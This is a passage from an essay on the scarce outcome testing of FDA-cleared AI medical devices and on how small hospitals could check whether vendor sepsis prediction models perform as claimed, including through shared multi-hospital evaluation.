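Critics of explanation want developers to prove that their tools help patients, but few have. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list up to December 2025. They could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the list had grown to 1,614 entries by October 2026, though some are new versions of older products.

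### Hospitals without a research department

One objection is that Michigan could run this test because it is a large university hospital. Most hospitals don't have a team of data scientists, and a small one may have few sepsis cases.

Even a small hospital can have enough cases in one year of records to detect a large failure. Suppose it has 2,000 admissions a year and 100 of the patients develop sepsis. If it measured an AUC of 0.63, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.69. That interval is wide, but it excludes 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range, so it would show that the model was not performing as described.

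A year would not be enough for small subgroups. If ten of the 100 patients with sepsis were on the maternity ward and the model caught three of them, its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from 11% to 60%.

Staffing is probably the bigger obstacle. Someone has to retrieve the scores, decide which patients really had sepsis, and do the statistics. The published tests in the review by Patel and colleagues come mostly from places that employ researchers, such as Michigan, Yale, Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic. Other hospitals may test their models without publishing the results, so this doesn't show that only large hospitals do so. But the interviews by Goerss and colleagues, several of them at university hospitals, suggest that the work is hard even there. Introducing a tool often took many months and sometimes more than a year. Some staff were reluctant to evaluate products that might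 never reach routine use, and junior doctors on temporary contracts took what they had learned with them when they left.

Model builders often leave this work undone too. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung and breathing problems around surgery. Only nine (15.3%) reported a test on data from another institution. In two studies of combined complications, the model performed substantially worse on later patients. Hospitals also record some important inputs inconsistently, such as estimated blood loss, so a model that depends on them may not transfer to another hospital even if the patients are similar.

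Lee and colleagues conclude that hospitals are more likely to succeed in the near term if they develop their own models or adapt existing ones locally. Doing so makes sense for a hospital with its own data centre, but it makes the problem worse for a small hospital, because adapting a model takes more data and skill than testing one, and the adapted model must also be tested.

It would be more practical for one team to run the same test for many hospitals. The small hospital would still have to supply its records, but it wouldn't need its own statisticians. Lyons and colleagues obtained results for nine hospitals in one study. Each hospital needs its own figure, because an average would have hidden the two where the sepsis model performed close to chance.
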